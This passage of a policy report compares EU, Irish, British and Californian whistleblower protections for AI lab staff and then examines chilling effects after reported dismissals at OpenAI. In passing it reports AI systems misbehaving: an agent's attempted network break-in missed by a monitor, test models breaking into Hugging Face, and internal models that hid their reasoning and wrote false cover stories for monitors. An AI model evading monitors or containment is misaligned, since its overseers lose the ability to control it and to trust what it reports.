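Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London and Dublin. Local employment law usually applies to staff in these offices, even when their employer is American. Suppose two of Dana's colleagues, Niamh in Dublin and Owen in London, maintain the same monitor, and each has found the flaw and written the same memo with the same transcripts.

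### The steps in the EU Whistleblower Directive

The main EU law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. A directive sets out what each member state's own law must achieve, so in practice Niamh would rely on Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act. Member states may give more protection than the Directive requires, but not less.

The Directive covers people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. Niamh needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach in a field the Directive covers, such as product safety, personal data or network security. The Directive also covers breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to, which helps someone who finds a flaw nine days before a launch.

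A researcher can first report a concern inside the company. An employer with at least 50 workers must run a confidential reporting channel, acknowledge her report within seven days and tell her within three months what it has done or plans to do. Member states must encourage people who don't fear retaliation to use this channel first when the company can fix the problem.

Niamh may also report directly to a public authority, which has the same deadlines but can take six months in justified cases. A report to an EU body gets the same protection as one to a national authority.

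Article 15 protects public disclosure, but only in any of these situations:

- She has reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action before the deadline.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, perhaps because someone might destroy the evidence.

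Niamh doesn't have three months to wait for an answer before the launch, so she would have to rely on one of the other two grounds, neither of which requires her to have reported to anyone first. But a judge would decide much later whether her grounds were reasonable, and might consider an agent's one failed attempt to break into a network worrying but not an imminent danger.

### Confidentiality, trade secrets and proof

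If Niamh's disclosure qualifies, under Article 21 she hasn't broken her confidentiality agreement or any other restriction on disclosure, and the company can't sue her for it. This protection applies only if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach she is reporting, which limits what she can attach. The transcript of the attempted break-in is probably necessary, but pages that describe the company's next model may not be, especially if she could easily have removed them.

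She is also not liable for how she got the documents, unless getting them was a crime in itself. This partly solves the problem Margaret Mitchell may have faced when gathering evidence at Google.

The Directive deals with trade secrets mainly by restricting what the recipient may do with them. If Niamh meets its conditions, her disclosure is also lawful under EU trade-secret law, and the authority may use or reveal the secrets only as far as needed to follow up. California's section 1102.5 instead has a trade-secret exception that puts the risk on the employee. No contract can take away Niamh's rights under the Directive or force her into private arbitration, whereas SB 53 does not rule out forced arbitration.

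If the company dismisses Niamh, she has to prove that she made a protected report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the company retaliated, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Under SB 53, Dana must first show that her memo contributed to her dismissal, but her employer then needs clear and convincing evidence, a standard the Directive doesn't set. Niamh can therefore shift the burden of proof more easily than Dana, but her employer may also find that burden easier to meet.

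### The link to the AI Act

Under Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, the Directive has applied to reports of infringements of the Act since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to assess job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. But Article 87 and the Act's general starting date are unchanged in the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

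The postponement matters little to Niamh because the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, so a shortcoming in an older model may not yet be an infringement.

She might still have trouble if Ireland hadn't updated its law, and the information site artificialintelligenceact.eu says some member states may be late in doing so. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that the Directive covered the AI Act even before August 2026, because the Act is a product safety law and the Directive already applied to product safety. The European Commission, the EU's executive, evidently disagreed. In November 2025 it invited AI staff to report breaches but told them that legal protection against retaliation would begin the following August, according to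 Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). AIWI's argument now matters mostly to people who reported before that date, and perhaps to those in countries that have been slow to update their laws.

### Dangers that break no rule

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but it doesn't make every promise in a company's safety policy legally binding. Dana can report the broken promise to monitor all agents as a violation of SB 53, but Niamh would have to argue that without the monitoring, her company isn't doing enough to reduce the risk. The company could reply that its other safeguards are adequate.

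The Act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. OpenAI was testing its models internally when the models broke into Hugging Face. An employee who had foreseen the break-in might therefore have had no infringement to report, although a lawyer could argue that a developer's duty to reduce systemic risks covers risks that arise during development. If the models had exposed personal data, the employee might have had a stronger case under data protection law.

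The Directive narrows this gap slightly because its definition of a breach includes lawful acts that defeat the purpose of the rules. That might cover a company's decision to keep a dangerous model in-house to avoid the Act's duties. Applying it to every danger that legislators failed to anticipate would be hard to justify.

Ireland's Act gives Niamh more protection than the Directive alone would. It also covers reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a rule. A colleague in a member state that adopted only the EU minimum would have to report a breach to be protected.

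### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an online reporting channel, described in the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, for people with a professional connection to the companies it supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They can write in any official EU language to report violations of the AI Act or other harmful practices, and they can attach documents.

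Users can remain anonymous while they follow the report's progress and answer questions through the tool's secure inbox. An investigator who doesn't understand one of Niamh's transcripts can therefore ask her about it, which wouldn't be possible if she had sent an unsigned letter. According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive the reports and need the user's consent before they share identifying details with anyone else. AIWI was impressed by these arrangements but acknowledged that it couldn't verify them in practice. It had also advised the AI Office on the channel's policies, so it was partly judging its own work.

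As with OpenAI's Integrity Line, the content of the memo could still reveal who wrote it. If the company identifies Niamh, the Directive protects her as though she had signed it. Members of the public have to use a separate channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details.

The AI Office invites a wider range of reports than the Directive protects. According to AIWI, the Office welcomes information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". EU law may not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, unless she reasonably believed that she was reporting a breach.

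Dana could use the tool from San Francisco, but at considerable risk. AIWI notes that the EU's protection against retaliation doesn't cover people outside the EU, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators as recipients. Her company could treat a report to the AI Office as an ordinary leak.

The AI Office can follow up by requiring a developer to hand over documents or by evaluating a model itself, if necessary with access to source code. Niamh might therefore send a short note listing the records to request and leave the transcripts where they are. She would reveal fewer secrets, and the company would find it harder to claim that she had disclosed more than necessary.

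### Britain's Employment Rights Act

Britain has no AI whistleblower law, but its general law covers more kinds of danger than the Directive does. The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* added a set of protections to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. For a disclosure to qualify, a worker must reasonably believe that making it is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of these things:

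- a criminal offence;
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- danger to anyone's health or safety;
- damage to the environment;
- deliberate concealment of any of the above.

Parliament has since added sexual harassment. The danger to health or safety doesn't have to be illegal or threaten more than one person, and it can arise in any country. Owen could report an agent running in California that might attack a hospital in Brazil. In 2013 Parliament removed a requirement to act in good faith, so a grudge against his manager would no longer defeat his claim, though it could reduce his compensation.

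The conditions for protection get stricter as information travels further from the company. If Owen tells his employer, he needs only the reasonable beliefs described above. He can also tell a lawyer to get legal advice. Outside the company, the safest recipient is usually a "prescribed person", generally a regulator that the government has named for a particular subject. To be protected when he tells a regulator, he must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within the regulator's remit.

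He can tell anyone else, including a journalist or an evaluator, if he believes the information is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain and is behaving reasonably in all the circumstances. He must also have already told his employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing, or reasonably expect punishment for telling either of them. If there is no suitable prescribed person, that last requirement is also met if he reasonably expects his employer to hide or destroy the evidence.

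Owen doesn't need to meet any of those further conditions if the failure is "exceptionally serious". The law doesn't define that phrase, and government guidance, *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, leaves it to tribunals to decide case by case. A flaw that let an agent shut down a hospital would probably qualify, but the flaw in Owen's case has not yet led to any harm. He must still act reasonably, and a tribunal would pay particular attention to whom he told.

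The Act also makes gagging clauses void to the extent that they would stop a worker making a protected disclosure. This applies to any agreement between a worker and an employer, so an exit agreement like the one OpenAI used until 2024 couldn't have stopped a former employee in London from disclosing a danger she was entitled to reveal. It could still have stopped her criticising the company's strategy. The rule doesn't cover contracts between companies, so an evaluator would remain bound by its agreement with the developer.

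If Owen's employer dismisses him mainly because of a protected disclosure, the dismissal is automatically unfair, however short a time he has worked there, and his compensation has no fixed cap. Showing that the disclosure was the main reason is harder than meeting California's test. British tribunals also sometimes accept that an employer objected to the way a worker made a disclosure rather than to the disclosure itself. A company that accused Owen of mishandling transcripts would try that argument.

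### Whether the AI Security Institute is a prescribed person

The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, is the obvious British body to understand Owen's memo, but it doesn't appear to be a prescribed person. The government's list of November 2025, *Whistleblowing* (2025), has entries for regulators of broadcasting, financial markets, data protection and much else, but apparently not for the institute. The government's June 2026 additions include the Security Industry Authority (SIA, 2026), which has similar initials but regulates private security firms.

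The AI Security Institute's omission from the list of prescribed persons is not surprising, because most of them are regulators. The institute's website calls it a research organisation within a government department, and de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as its directors. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. If staff could safely report their employers to the institute, some companies might become less willing to give it access. Parliament could remove this problem by giving the institute a right of access. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) treats access to models and protection for whistleblowers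 as two of ten gaps in British AI regulation.

For now, Owen's best official recipient may be the Health and Safety Executive, which covers dangers to the public from people's work. He could also go to the Information Commissioner about personal data, or to his MP. None of them is likely to know much about monitoring AI agents. He could still send the memo to the institute, but he would have to meet the stricter conditions that apply to disclosures to a journalist. Dana has an advantage because SB 53 protects reports to any federal authority, which probably includes the American government's own AI testing centre.

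### Giving an evaluator a document without written permission

Suppose Niamh and Owen each send the memo and transcripts to a private evaluator that is already testing their company's models. Their managers had told them to be helpful, but nobody had approved the document in writing. The company dismisses both for leaking.

Niamh's position is uncertain because a private evaluator isn't a public authority, and it is an internal channel only if the company has appointed it to run one, which the Directive allows. It is also unclear whether sending a document privately to an evaluator counts as public disclosure. The Directive's preamble mentions civil society organisations as possible recipients, which could describe a nonprofit like METR. But its definition of public disclosure requires making the information available in the public domain, and an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement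 would keep it private. Read literally, the Directive could protect Niamh for posting the memo online but not for showing it privately to an expert. Irish law appears to avoid this result by applying conditions like those in Article 15 to disclosures to any other recipient. She would still need to show that the danger was imminent, that an authority had ignored her, or that going to one was too risky or pointless. The last of these is harder to argue now that the AI Office has an anonymous inbox.

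Owen has a somewhat better chance. If his company had a procedure that allowed staff to raise concerns with the evaluator, British law would treat his disclosure as one to his employer, with no extra conditions. A manager's casual encouragement probably isn't a procedure, but a regular practice of sending such concerns to the evaluator might be. Without such a procedure, he must meet the stricter test for outside recipients. It would help if he had given his manager the memo first and allowed time for a reply. A tribunal is also likely to see an evaluator with relevant expertise and a duty of confidentiality as a more reasonable choice than a newspaper.

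Neither of them would need written permission if the disclosure qualified for protection, because their confidentiality agreements couldn't be enforced against it. If the disclosure didn't qualify, the agreements would apply in full.

| Question | Dana, San Francisco | Niamh, Dublin | Owen, London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she or he report a lawful danger? | Yes, if it is catastrophic | Yes, under Irish law if it threatens health or safety | Yes, if it threatens health or safety |
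| Which public body is best placed to understand the report? | Probably a federal AI testing centre | The EU AI Office, if there may be a breach of the AI Act | The AI Security Institute, but only on the stricter terms |
| Can the law protect a disclosure to an evaluator? | No | Possibly, if the danger is imminent or official routes have failed | Possibly, if a tribunal finds it reasonable |
| What must the employee prove about the dismissal? | That the report probably contributed to it | Only that she made a protected report and lost her job | Usually that the report may have been the main reason |

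California treats disclosures to evaluators differently because its legislators wrote a closed list of recipients, partly to protect trade secrets. British and Irish law can protect disclosures to other recipients if the employee's choice was justified. California's list gives companies and employees more certainty. Dana can find out in advance that METR isn't on it, while Owen may have to wait for a tribunal to decide whether he was reasonable. But a closed list allows no exception for an employee who took an urgent warning to the people best able to understand it.

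The Directive also does more for evaluators' own staff. It covers people who discover a breach at another organisation they deal with through their work, so an evaluator's employee in Dublin could report a developer to the AI Office with legal protection, whereas SB 53 probably wouldn't cover her at all. The Directive protects her employer too and counts cancelling a contract as retaliation, so a developer that ended an assessment because of her report might be breaking the law.

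Employees in Britain and Ireland can also challenge an ordinary dismissal as unfair once they have worked for long enough, even if they have no whistleblower claim. Korbak, who says he was simply doing his job, might have had no protected disclosure to rely on there either, but OpenAI would still have had to give a tribunal a fair reason for dismissing him. The tribunal would also have asked whether the company told him what he had done wrong and let him respond before it decided. By his account, it did neither.

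## The chilling effect and the evidence for it

A dismissal can also lead the remaining staff to conclude that talking about safety problems is risky, and their managers and outside evaluators may then stop hearing about some of those problems. This loss of lawful or useful speech is called a chilling effect. The term doesn't cover deterring an engineer from selling secrets to a rival, which every company is entitled to do.

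Korbak, Balesni and Wang say that their dismissals are having a chilling effect at OpenAI. There are good general reasons to expect such an effect, but it is very hard to observe because people who decide to keep quiet rarely disclose that decision.

### How one dismissal affects other people's decisions

An employee who finds a danger has to weigh the good that speaking up might do against the harm it might do her. The good depends on how bad the danger is and how likely anyone is to act on her warning. The harm depends on how likely the company is to punish her and how much she would lose. Because strangers get most of the benefit while she bears nearly all of the harm, a fairly small increase in the risk of punishment can be enough to keep her quiet.

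Suppose Dana answers an evaluator's questions most weeks, at her manager's request, and has never thought of this as risky. Then her company dismisses a colleague who dealt with the same evaluator, and says only that he mishandled sensitive information. He may have handed over the recipe for training a model, which would leave Dana as safe as before, or he may have done exactly what she does. If she thinks there is even a one-in-five chance that he did what she does, she has reason to worry about her own job, though no rule has changed and her manager still wants her to answer. If the company had explained what he did, she could have compared it with her own conduct.

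A researcher who fears retaliation might keep talking to an outside evaluator but answer only the exact question asked, or hold back a concern until she has better proof. The evaluator would learn less even while hearing from her every week, so counting meetings or emails would not reveal the change.

People also keep quiet because they think speaking is pointless. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, and workers say the company added no security measures afterwards. A colleague who heard about that might not bother to report her own concerns, even if she wasn't afraid of losing her job.

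### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten employees know of a danger and each independently reports it with probability 0.3. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one report is about 97%. If a dismissal lowers each person's probability to 0.05, the chance of at least one report falls to about 40%. If only three people know, the same drop in probability lowers the chance of at least one report from about 66% to 14%.

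| People who know | Chance that each reports | At least one report | At least two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 97% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 40% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 66% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 14% | Under 1% |

In the top row, seven of the ten employees stay silent on average, yet someone almost certainly reveals the danger. A company can have many timid employees and still hear about its problems if enough people know about each one. Need-to-know rules such as OpenAI's "tenting" reduce the number who know. A company that both restricts information and frightens its staff may move from the top row to the bottom.

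The chance of a second report falls even more sharply. A second report matters because executives can dismiss one worried engineer as mistaken more easily than two, and an outside assessor needs more than one person's word before it can publish.

These calculations assume that the employees decide independently, which is unrealistic when they all hear about the same dismissal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the dismissal frightens all ten employees, lowering each one's probability of reporting from 0.3 to 0.05, and a 50% chance that it affects none of them. Each person's average probability is then 0.175. Treating the ten as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one report, but the true figure is 69%, because half the time all ten are frightened together. In the extreme case, where all ten copy one respected colleague, the group is no more likely to produce a report than that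 colleague alone.

People can also make each other braver. Staff who see a colleague criticise the company and keep her job may decide they can do the same, and several hundred people who sign a petition are much harder to dismiss than one who writes a memo.

### Studies from other industries

In the best-known study of corporate whistleblowers, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and worked out who had exposed each one. Employees had exposed about 17% of them. Of the employees whose names were known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly as a result.

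That figure probably overstates the risk for an average employee who raises a concern. It covers only people who exposed large frauds and whose names became known, and it relies on their own accounts. Someone who told her manager about a false invoice and saw the company correct it would not appear in the data. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, found a lower rate in its survey of government staff for *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). Among those who had reported wrongdoing and thought others had identified them as the source, about a third said they had faced reprisals or been threatened with them.

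We can't tell from either number whether fear of punishment causes silence. To find out, a researcher needs something that changes how much people lose when they are dismissed without changing how much there is to report. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used changes in American states' unemployment benefits. Higher benefits make dismissal less frightening without making a factory any safer or more dangerous. The paper compared these changes with complaints to the federal workplace safety regulator and found that employees complained more when benefits rose. This is fairly direct evidence that some people who know of a danger keep quiet because they can't afford to be out of work.

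The effect at AI companies is probably in the same direction but of a different size. Unemployment benefits would replace only a tiny part of a frontier researcher's income. She can usually find well-paid work quickly, which makes dismissal less of a threat, but she may also lose equity worth far more than a year's salary. If she wants to study the most advanced models, only a few employers have them, and a reputation for leaking could deter all of those employers from hiring her. The study measured what happens when dismissal becomes less costly, whereas a dismissal like Korbak's mainly makes people think that punishment is more likely, and they may react differently to that.

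Money can also encourage people to speak. Dyck and his co-authors found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government often pays informants a share of what it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Few AI safety problems would earn an informant a payment, since such problems usually don't involve defrauding the government or investors.

Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that companies would lose a lot of information even if they never dismissed anyone. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% of them recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. They most often cited fear of being seen negatively, for instance as a troublemaker. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) found that many employees follow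 unwritten rules, such as never embarrassing the boss in front of others or going over the boss's head. People can believe in these rules without having seen anyone punished at their current company.

Forty interviews can't show how common silence is. But the research is a reason not to blame all silence on the latest dismissal, since an OpenAI employee who keeps a worry to herself this month might have done so last year too.

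AI safety staff differ from most of these employees in some ways that discourage speaking up and others that encourage it. An accountant who finds forged invoices usually knows that something is wrong, whereas a safety researcher with a strange transcript may be unsure whether it shows a danger, and that doubt makes it easier to say nothing. But many safety researchers took their jobs because they were worried about AI, and their employers pay them to look for problems. Korbak and colleagues themselves write that until they were dismissed, OpenAI staff could disagree openly about safety and were encouraged to consult outside experts. If that is right, a chilling effect could suppress more useful speech at OpenAI than at most employers.

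### Warnings by AI staff before the dismissals

Most of the public evidence about how freely AI staff speak dates from before October 2026, so it can show what the culture was like then but not how the dismissals changed it.

| Date | Who spoke | Position at the time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Had left OpenAI | Pressure on research about the risks of AGI |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig | Resigning from Anthropic and OpenAI | Pressure on people's values; advertising in ChatGPT |
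| July 2026 | 1,171 people, 394 of them from OpenAI | Mostly serving staff | The need for ways to slow AI development |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Had just left Anthropic | The risk that AI kills everyone |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks | Serving staff at Anthropic | The same |
| **October 2026, after the dismissals** | Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Dismissed by OpenAI | Fear among their former colleagues |
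| **November 2026, after the dismissals** | More than two dozen unnamed sources | Inside and outside OpenAI and Anthropic | Dangerous unreleased models |

Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, described a "chilling effect" two years before the dismissals. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported that he meant an effect on staff trying to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. His complaint was about how the company reviewed papers, not about dismissals, though OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov only four months earlier. Kokotajlo had left the company when he made it, so he was relying partly on what friends there told him.

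Kokotajlo told Goldman that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, only about 16 remained, because people were "individually giving up". When the most worried employees leave, a company hears fewer warnings, even if those who stay are no more afraid to speak. Kokotajlo also thought that the majority's opinion and people's own incentives shaped what staff considered a reasonable view. Whistleblower protections would not lead an employee who has adopted the majority's view to speak up, because she isn't withholding a concern.

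#### The petition

The strongest evidence of openness at OpenAI is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition that 394 of the company's employees signed, about a third of the 1,171 signatories. The petition's website lists signatories by name, and some added comments that went further than the petition. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", a process in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating rate.

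But these employees were not defying OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. The official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted in favour of developing the means to control the pace of AI, according to Huxiu's Chinese news report *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. It did not accuse any company of wrongdoing or ask OpenAI to change what it was doing at the time.

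Meta's signatories may have shown more independence. Huxiu reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly opposed this way of thinking on the day of the petition, while the company's chief scientist for AI signed it. But people may have signed before they knew what Zuckerberg would say, so their signatures aren't clear proof of courage. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) shows that more than 1,100 people had signed by the end of that day.

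A comparison with the Right to Warn letter of June 2024 suggests that the company's attitude matters a good deal. That letter did criticise AI companies and asked them to give up some of their power over staff, and all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The company's support for the petition can't be the only difference, because the two documents came two years apart and OpenAI had meanwhile published a policy on raising concerns. But that support is a plausible reason why hundreds of people signed the petition by name when those four did not sign the letter by name.

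#### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune reported in its headline that he had spent three years at Anthropic, but that figure includes his time at OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he was also criticising.

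Coxon's posts show that an AI researcher could attack two frontier developers in front of a huge audience. They show much less about people who want to keep their jobs, because he had already resigned and could not be dismissed. The same applies to Sharma, who left Anthropic in February with a letter about "pressures to set aside what matters most", and to Hitzig, who announced her departure from OpenAI in a newspaper essay two days later. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* called this "loud quitting". It might even be a sign of a chilling effect, if people feel able to criticise a company only when they leave. But people also resign because they no longer want to take part in the work, and both Sharma and Hitzig gave reasons of that sort.

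Coxon also revealed very little about Anthropic. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that under pressure to race "you have to cut corners". He could say this without disclosing any test result, flaw or internal dispute, so a strict confidentiality agreement needn't have stopped him.

Hubinger and Marks took more of a risk because they still worked at Anthropic. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) quotes Hubinger's reply to Coxon, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Marks wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years. Their posts are also a small example of people joining in after one person speaks out. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the petition in July, so they could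 reasonably expect him to tolerate such views.

An employee considering a similar public warning could conclude from the response in Washington that it would get a lot of attention but change little. Solender reports that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days, but Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong".

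These episodes are reasonably good evidence that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic felt free to discuss the dangers of AI in general, but weak evidence that they felt free to disclose a particular problem. An employee can say that AI might kill everyone and still be close to her employer's official position. If she says that the company's monitor misses half of what its agents do, she is revealing something her employer may regard as a secret and would probably prefer people not to know. Evaluators need specific disclosures like this much more than general warnings.

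### What has happened since October

Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that people they had worked with at OpenAI had become "afraid to speak" and were guessing what they were allowed to say. The letter didn't quote any of these people or say how many there were, possibly to protect them. The three were well placed to hear from friends at OpenAI, but they no longer worked there, and they had an interest in showing that the dismissals had done harm.

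In a post quoted by NPR, Wang described the message to staff as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Reading this may have made staff more afraid. She wasn't necessarily wrong to write it, but a chilling effect can come from how former employees describe a dismissal as well as from the dismissal itself.

OpenAI has told the public and its staff that it did not dismiss the three for raising concerns. If employees believe this, the dismissals should frighten only those who have mishandled information. They may have good reason to believe it, since they can read the company's internal policies and some worked closely with the three. OpenAI may also have told them more than it told the public. But Wang wrote that people inside were hearing only "vague rumors", and a careful employee cannot judge her own conduct against a general denial.

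The best evidence that staff have not fallen silent came on 24 November in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources described internal debates at the two companies. They said internal models had become difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees of frontier developers said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

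This is much closer to safety information than anything in Coxon's posts, and people disclosed it nearly eight weeks after the dismissals. So the dismissals didn't stop insiders from talking. But Mills doesn't say how many of the sources worked at OpenAI, and some were outside both companies. If most of the employees among them worked at Anthropic, the article would be weak evidence about fear at OpenAI.

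All of these sources are unnamed, and many of them probably were afraid of losing their jobs. But people who describe confidential matters to reporters have nearly always asked for anonymity, as did the person who told The Information about Izmailov's dismissal in 2024. Anonymity would be evidence of a new chilling effect only if the same people would have given their names before October, which seems unlikely for disclosures like these.

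Both the letter and the Axios story could be accurate. An employee who talks to METR usually does so under her own name, on company systems, where her employer can look up what she wrote. A reporter will try to protect her identity. If the dismissals made talking to evaluators seem riskier, some staff may now prefer to talk to the press. OpenAI would then have more leaks and less expert scrutiny, and the public would get dramatic claims that nobody has been able to check. There is no direct evidence that staff have made this switch, but it would be more consistent than a general silence with what Korbak and Balesni say they were told.

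Some chill at OpenAI seems likely, mostly in dealings with outside safety organisations. Two of the three researchers say the company complained about their dealings with these organisations, and it hasn't publicly explained what the researchers did wrong. The size of the effect is unknown, since no published survey appears to have asked AI staff before and after October whether they would raise a concern.

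### Whether firm rules make speech safer

Strict enforcement doesn't always frighten people. If a hospital dismisses a nurse for selling patients' records, the other nurses won't become afraid to discuss patients with doctors, because they know what she did and that it has nothing to do with their own work.

The same could be true at an AI company. Executives who trust their staff to keep secrets can let them speak to evaluators without a lawyer in the room and give the evaluators more access. If an employee really did pass a new model's design to a rival, dismissing her might protect that arrangement for everyone else. OpenAI made a similar point in the statement ABC News quotes, saying it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

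But the hospital's nurses are calm because they know the reason for the dismissal. When a company gives only a general reason, careful employees can't rule out that they have done the same thing. Losing managers' trust is also harder to guard against than breaking a rule. Before she answers an evaluator, Dana can check the written policy, but she has no way to check whether her managers have started to find her too friendly with outsiders.

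Clear rules, which both OpenAI and the researchers seem to want, wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a clear rule can still stop useful speech. For example, a rule against ever talking to an evaluator without written approval would be clear, but it would end most of the informal remarks that evaluators hope to hear when they work on site.

### Data that would measure the effect

The obvious data are monthly counts of the concerns staff raise inside each company. OpenAI presumably knows how many reports its Integrity Line received in September and in November 2026. It could also see whether a larger share were made anonymously, which might be a sign of fear even if the total stayed the same. California's Attorney General will start publishing some figures in 2027, but they will exclude reports made only to the company.

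Raw counts of reports could easily mislead. The models became more capable over the same months, which gave staff more to worry about, so reports might have risen even if each person had become less willing to make one. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would help a little, because both companies were dealing with more dangerous models and only OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers. But Anthropic's staff read the same news, and some may have become more cautious too.

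Investigators could measure this better after an incident by establishing how many employees had noticed the flaw beforehand and how many of them had told someone with the power to fix it. That would give a rough estimate of the probability in the invented example. Two people are known to have warned OpenAI's executives before the Hugging Face break-in, which would be encouraging if three employees had noticed the weak monitoring but alarming if 40 had. Investigators would need to promise not to punish the people who had kept quiet, or few would admit it.

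Evaluators also have useful records. METR could check whether, after 1 October, OpenAI's staff answered its questions more slowly, referred them to someone else more often or volunteered information less often. The terms of access changed in November, however, so some of any difference would be due to the new contracts rather than fear. Looking at October separately would help, because the dismissals were recent and the new programme had not yet begun.

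An outside organisation could also survey staff anonymously, using a short story instead of asking them directly whether they are afraid. Everyone would read about an engineer who finds a flaw and is thinking of telling an approved evaluator. A random half would also read that her company recently dismissed a colleague for sending model designs to a competitor. The other half would read only that it dismissed him for mishandling sensitive information. If far fewer people in the second group said they would tell the evaluator, the vague explanation would be the likely cause. People don't always do what they say they would in a survey, but the experiment would be cheap and wouldn't require any company to reveal secrets.

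## Proposals for protecting disclosure without exposing secrets

Almost everyone who wants AI staff to speak more freely accepts that AI developers have real secrets. The disagreement is about who should decide what counts as a secret and who outside the company may hear one. Developers mostly decide both themselves, and there is a serious argument for leaving it that way.

### The argument for strict confidentiality

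A leak could let a rival copy a training method or a criminal exploit a monitor's blind spot, and nobody can take a secret back once it has spread. An employee may also misjudge how useful a fact would be to a rival, because need-to-know rules hide from her the other facts the rival could combine it with.

But much safety information would help neither rivals nor criminals. A competitor would gain little from knowing how many tasks Dana's monitor missed, though a regulator would be very interested. Telling one evaluator in confidence is also far less risky than making the information public. And secrecy can make the secrets themselves less safe, because there is less pressure to fix weak security if nobody outside hears about it. OpenAI's executives, for example, told neither the public nor the FBI about the 2023 hack.

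This reply is weaker when the warning and the secret are the same fact, as may have been true of Balesni's proposals and the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Evaluators can also lose secrets, as the theft of METR's access key suggests.

Defenders of strict rules also argue that colleagues speak freely only if they trust one another, and that engineers write frank notes about a failed safeguard because they expect only colleagues to read them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which reviews plants and, for similar reasons, keeps its findings from the public. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the government withhold reports that the institute had shared with it in confidence.

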